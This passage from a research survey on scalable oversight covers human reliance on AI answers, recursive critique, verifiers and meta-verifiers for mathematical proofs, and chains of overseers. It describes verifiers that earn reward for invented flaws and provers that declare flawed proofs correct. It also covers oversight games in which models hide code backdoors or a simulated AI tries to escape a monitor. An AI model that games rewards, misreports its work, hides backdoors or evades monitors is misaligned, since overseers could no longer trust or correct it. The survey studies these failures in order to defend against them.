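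On questions of fact, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment, but not on reading comprehension questions. Deference could explain the pattern, but harder questions could also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that few participants knew. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%.

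Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which the model was wrong at first but the person reached the right answer. In 40, the person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together useful information. In another 20, the model had simply changed its answer. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

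The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions in similar subjects, spending about 20 minutes on each. They read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online without AI. One group also received the model's suggestions of what to check. That group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, not a significant difference. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would have helped, so the result is weak evidence about how much good suggestions could help.

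Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied widely, and the best two, 90% and 88%, were higher than those of all 106 people who had seen the model's answer.

When the model was wrong, people in both main groups became more confident in its answer after their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. However, both main groups saw the model's answer, so the study can't rule out that online sources on these questions were misleading.

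### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to an AI assistant, which would cancel the benefit of involving a person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help have this effect. The task was to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, a model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed.

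The model was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority votes. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority votes. Using the human majority on these 280 sentences and the model's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the model's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Only the search results with selected quotations improved on this significantly, raising accuracy to 73.3%. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people with the quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the scores were 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, a difference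 small enough to be due to chance.

Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 86% when the model was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People relied too much on the verdict even though the instructions warned that it could be incorrect. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people ignored the long text.

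The next table compares these results with those of Recchia and colleagues. The help was a conversation in the first row, a written answer in the second, and search results with quotations in the third.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist questions, no outside sources | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Specialist questions, online research | 73% | 75% | 74% |
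| Fact-checking, 280 uncertain sentences | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |

People with help outperformed the model only where people without help already did. Across all the fact-checking sentences, people with help did worse than the model alone. The researchers then combined the two, using majority votes from people with quotations on the uncertain sentences and the model's verdict on the rest. This raised accuracy to 91.3%, though that figure may be somewhat high because they chose the 62% cut-off using the same data and some participants had already practised the task.

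With practice, unassisted individuals improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set in a later round. The quotations no longer helped labellers on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A form of help that tests well with new labellers could therefore harm their work a few months later.

### Whether the help improved training

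Neither OpenAI study trained a policy on labels that people had made with the help of critiques. Saunders and colleagues left this as a next step. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare policies trained by RLHF on labels made with and without critiques, but they considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better policies, and acknowledged that this could be wrong if critics introduced consistent new biases.

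Suppose unassisted labellers pick the better program 75% of the time, whatever the bug. A reward model fitted to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the better program about 1.1 points higher. With a critic's help, the labellers are right 95% of the time, except on the 5% of comparisons that involve a bug the critic describes as good practice, where they are right only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy rises to 92%, but the reward model now scores programs with that bug about 0.4 points higher than sound ones. Training would then make the bug more common, even though the labels had become more accurate on average.

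OpenAI's book experiment is the closest thing to a direct test. Training on judgments made with the model's help brought no measurable improvement, but in that experiment the help replaced the original text instead of adding to it.

Other studies improved reward models with critiques or with a mixture of human and AI labelling, but they did not isolate the effect of helping people judge. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave model-written critiques directly to the reward model, along with the answers it had to score. One good critique helped about as much as 40 ordinary human comparisons. In *EnGRICH* (2026), people instead write critiques for a small part of the training data, and a reward model that writes its own critiques learns from them what to look for.

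*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested several ways of selecting comparisons for training a reward model. Adding comparisons without checking them brought almost no improvement, while human checking brought the largest gain, 2.3 points over a model trained on the starting data. This is evidence that careful human labels still improve reward models. It does not show whether AI help made those labels better, because the experiment did not compare people working with AI to people working alone.

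## Checking the checkers: critiques of critiques and meta-verifiers

People who worked with CriticGPT helped mainly by deleting its false alarms, so they were judging critiques as well as code. Judging a critique may be easier than writing one, because the critique shows where to look. The inductive argument for recursive reward modelling requires judging to get easier at each further level. If it does, people could supervise work far beyond their own ability by judging only the top level of critiques. But each level takes effort that could instead go into getting more independent opinions at a lower level, so an extra level is worth adding only if it helps more than those opinions would.

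### Three levels of human critique

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this on 32 graduates, most of whom had worked as full-time data annotators. At the bottom level, people answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. A critic then compared two of these answers and gave their own. A second-level judge read the two answers and two critiques, and a third-level judge also read two second-level judgments. Each task had 64 questions, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at every level.

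A third-level verdict takes seven pieces of work, including the verdict itself. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort, such as a vote among seven people who had each answered alone. On the maths questions, each piece of work took about 15 minutes, so it is fair to count them equally.

| Level | School maths, one judgment | School maths, equal-effort vote | English reading, one judgment | English reading, equal-effort vote |
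|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Third level | 93.8% | 93.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

Three levels of critique raised accuracy on school maths questions by 27.5 points, but a simple vote among seven answers produced about 70% of that gain. The remaining 7.8 points amount to five questions. A vote among second-level judgments came within two questions of the third level.

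Wen and colleagues ran three more tasks, on Chinese reading, visual puzzles and civil service questions, with only two levels of critique. Across all five tasks, the second level scored 0 to 4 points higher than an equal-effort vote among first-level critiques. The first level therefore produced most of the benefit, and the later gains are small for a test with 64 questions.

The judges did more than count earlier verdicts. If third-level judges had followed the majority of the verdicts they saw, they would have scored 87.5% on maths and 60.2% on English. They could also see the original question and all the earlier reasoning, so they could use that reasoning to solve the problem again. The experiment shows that people can build on each other's work, but it is weaker evidence that a judge at the top level needs less ability than one at the bottom.

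### When a model writes the lower levels

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues used harder questions, on which two Qwen2.5 models did better than the annotators. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, and people judged the highest level in each case.

| Task and model | Model's own answers | People answering alone | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
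|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who read the model's answers did better than the model, which is encouraging, but further levels did not steadily improve the results. With the larger model on maths, judging critiques instead of answers gained one question, and the next level lost three. In three of the four rows, the last level did worse than the one before. Wen and colleagues did not compare these results with an equal-effort vote among several of the model's answers, which might have done as well.

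They also removed the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's outputs often disagree, so a judge can see that there is something to decide. When a model makes the same mistake every time, the judge has no such warning. The design leaves out this case, which matters most for supervising a stronger system.

When models did all the judging themselves, their critiques and higher-level critiques struggled to beat their first answers on most of the benchmarks. On competition maths questions that Qwen2.5-14B had found hard, its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 35.9% over three levels. Some of that rise may be an artefact, since choosing questions on which the first answers did badly makes later attempts look better.

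The model's tendency to accept answers that agree may explain why the extra levels helped so little. Qwen2.5-14B's critique reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when it read two correct answers, 1.1% when it read two wrong ones, and 55.5% when it read one of each. With one of each, the figure at the third level was only 52.3%, little better than chance. Because the model almost always accepted what its inputs agreed on, adding more levels of critique is unlikely to correct a shared mistake. Newer or specially trained models may do better.

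### How a verifier can earn full marks for invented flaws

Wen and colleagues trained nobody to judge critiques. DeepSeek did train a model for this, and used it to improve another model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Experts scored model-written proofs of contest problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any flaws and predicts the score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the prediction is $s'$, the verifier earns

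$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that its response has the right format.

This reward depends only on the score, not on the list of flaws. Suppose a proof assumes in step five that a function is continuous without showing it, and the experts give it 0.5. A verifier could miss the gap, wrongly report that step two divides by zero, and still receive the full reward of 1 for predicting 0.5. A model using this analysis to repair the proof would rewrite a sound step and leave the gap. Generative PRMs that learn only from correct verdicts have the same weakness.

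Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses by whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades, then included its rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms multiply, a rating of 0 for the invented division by zero reduces the reward from 1 to 0. After this training, one model could do both the verifier's and the meta-verifier's jobs.

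The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores did not change. This would be expected if the method mainly removes invented flaws. But the meta-verifier both rated the analyses and supplied part of the training reward, so overoptimisation could explain some of the rise. The meta-verifier also checks only the flaws that an analysis reports, so only the experts' scores penalise the verifier for flaws it leaves out.

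### Rewarding a prover for reporting its own errors

DeepSeek next used the verifier as a reward model for a prover, the model that writes the proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the prover tended to declare it correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded both the proof $Y$ and the prover's assessment $Z$ of it:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

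Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, which also serves as $s$, and $s'$ is the score the prover gives itself.

The verifier scores a proof with a minor gap at 0.5. If the prover describes the gap accurately and also gives itself 0.5, then $R_Z$ is 1 and the total is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1, or 0.62. If it rates the proof as perfect, $R_{\text{score}}$ falls to 0.5, and the total is at most 0.50, or only 0.38 if the meta-verification rating is 0. Repairing the gap and correctly rating the proof as sound earns 1. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix errors before finishing, and to report any that remain.

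These incentives depend on the verifier detecting the gap. If it misses the gap and scores the proof at 1, an honest self-score lowers the prover's maximum reward. A prover that gives its proof 0.5 can earn at most 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5, or 0.88, while one that gives its proof a 1 can earn 1.

### Replacing the human labels

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. DeepSeek first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, which is the kind of help that recursive reward modelling proposes. It then automated the whole procedure:

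1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes $m$ checks of whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw passes, the proof receives 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

Repetition helps when a flaw is hard but not impossible for the verifier to detect. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching it, 32 independent analyses have about a 97% chance of catching it at least once. The second step keeps the extra analyses from filling the data with false alarms. However, if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw receive a 1 no matter how many analyses the verifier produces, and the next verifier is trained on those labels.

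This procedure completely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement. The procedure is close to a working example of recursive reward modelling, since each round's model helps produce the labels for the next. But it differs from the inductive argument, in which a person assisted by a helper makes the judgment at every level.

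### What experts graded and what the system graded itself

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. The table separates the results by who judged them.

| Result | Judge |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025: 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
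| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024: 73.8% of the points | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate contest: 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench: ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 in-house problems: ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | Its own verifier |
| 31 olympiad shortlist problems: proofs improve with repeated revision | Its own verifier |
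| Quality of the verifier's analyses: 0.85 to 0.96 | Its own meta-verifier |

The contest results are strong evidence that the whole system works. The best human score on the same Putnam paper was 90. The proofs for the problems that experts counted as fully solved had also passed all 64 checks, so the verifier's approval was evidence of a correct proof. The comparison on in-house problems is less convincing, because DeepSeek had trained its prover to score well with this verifier and the rival models had no such training.

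Shao and colleagues did not train a second prover without the meta-verifier, so it is unclear how much the meta-verifier contributed to the score of 118, compared with the verifier, the revisions and the large amount of computation.

### Proof verifiers in 2026

In a later study, *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect. They trained a verifier for university-level proofs and tested each addition to its training on 94 held-out proofs. The F1 scores combine the two accuracies as in ProcessBench.

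| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for its verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for its verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labelled difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired, correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if all eight checks accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

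Rewarding the verifier's reasons as well as its verdict added 2.6 points, a useful but uncertain gain with so few proofs. Running the finished verifier eight times and accepting only unanimous approvals helped about as much. Adding correct proofs to a training set full of flawed ones helped far more. The meta-verifier compared each analysis with an expert's, which made its task easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, but it can't help label proofs that no expert has examined.

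Kong and colleagues also measured how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They scored 11 models on 888 proofs, first by verdict alone and then by verdict and reasons. The average F1 fell by 9 points, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 on the stricter measure. A benchmark that checks only verdicts therefore makes verifiers look better than they are.

Their results also bear on whether checking work is easier than producing it. Models that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones, but not much better at verification overall. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrote the best proofs, yet it accepted 112 proof attempts with fatal flaws and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict about minor matters.

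Other developers have done without a full meta-verifier. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 20,000 proofs, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. Most of the labels required five unanimous judgments from three language models, and people then audited samples of each type of proof. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs labelled by people. But because even a random verdict is right about half the time, training also rewarded repetitive or broken reasoning that happened to reach the correct verdict. Once such text appeared, the model could deteriorate badly within five to ten updates. The team therefore added another model that cancels the reward when the writing is malformed. This model does not assess the mathematics, so a fluent account of an invented flaw would still pass.

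Sometimes a simple rule can check the reasons for a verdict. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether an image matches its description and to draw a box around any error. The reward for each box is its overlap with a labelled box. Training with boxes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 65.4% to 67.1%. Training with written explanations, judged by a language model, gave 67.0%, but computing each reward took about a thousand times as long. Zhang and colleagues also found that combining the verdict and the reasons in one reward, as DeepSeek did, barely improved verdicts. A model that can't yet get the verdict right gets no reward for giving good reasons, so they recommend training the two skills on separate examples.

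*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence from outside mathematics and images, using a system that reviews research papers. It started from reviews with about 17 complaints per paper and had the system reconsider them. Major unwarranted criticism fell by 7.4 percentage points, and coverage of the real issues hardly changed. An earlier version of the revision step had changed none of the initial complaints on 320 papers, so adding a revision step does not guarantee that the critique will change.

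### Chains of overseers

Meta-verifiers deal with mistakes and invented flaws. A chain of overseers may also face a model that is trying to deceive them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or withstand a deceptive opponent:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
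- **Debate:** a judge decides between two debaters.
- **Backdoor Code:** an auditor looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

They gave each model separate ratings as overseer and opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer is rated $E_G$ and the opponent $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

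They then plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the overseer but hardly helped the opponent. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponent more. More able opponents were no better at hiding a backdoor, but they more often wrote one that worked.

Engels and colleagues used these curves to calculate what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next. Oversight succeeds only if every step succeeds. In the following example, which uses their formula with invented numbers, the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability.

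| Steps in the chain | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Shorter steps are safer, but they make the chain longer and give it more places to fail, so the best number of steps here is four. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps slightly less often. A chain can therefore only extend an advantage the overseer already has.

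Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate in each of the four games at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game. The rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above chance, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates.

These rates are rough guides at best. The researchers simulated only single steps and calculated the rates for chains by assuming that a failure at one step does not make others more likely. Overseers that share a blind spot would violate that assumption. The models were also instructed to play deceptive roles, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

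### Where a proof checker can replace the judge

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check proofs without a learned verifier or meta-verifier. Both the theorem and its proof must be in a formal language, and if the proof compiles, it is correct. Developers can therefore use a proof assistant to train and test a prover on contest problems that have formal statements. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in prose.

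Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that rewards from such checks may still depend on rules or references that people created. Much mathematics is also written only in prose. AI systems now write long proofs, including solutions to long-standing open problems, but translating a prose proof into Lean takes expert effort.

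*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to train a model that judges proofs written in prose. A language model writes each step of a proof twice, once in prose and once in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version compiles. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The method labels the prose steps before the first failure "correct", and the failing step and all later ones "incorrect". This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs with no human annotation.

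A mathematically sound step can fail in Lean because of a detail in the formal code. Claude Opus 5 read proofs from an early version of the data and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled "incorrect", but disputed only one of the 52 labelled "correct". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model sort the failures, and discarded the proofs whose first failure was in the formalisation. Some bad labels probably remain, since Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 steps sound in the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error. Lean checks the formal code exactly, but turning its result into a label for the prose proof again relies on a learned model's judgement.

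Even so, a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on the labels outperformed one trained on OpenAI's human labels on four of five benchmarks. On olympiad proofs graded by people, its balanced accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the other verifier. It did worse on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble OpenAI's data. When choosing among 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 32.4% for a random choice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a judge model, so the advantage may come partly from training on proofs instead of short-answer solutions. They suggest that test suites and scientific simulators could provide similar labels in other fields where an exact tool can check parts of an argument.
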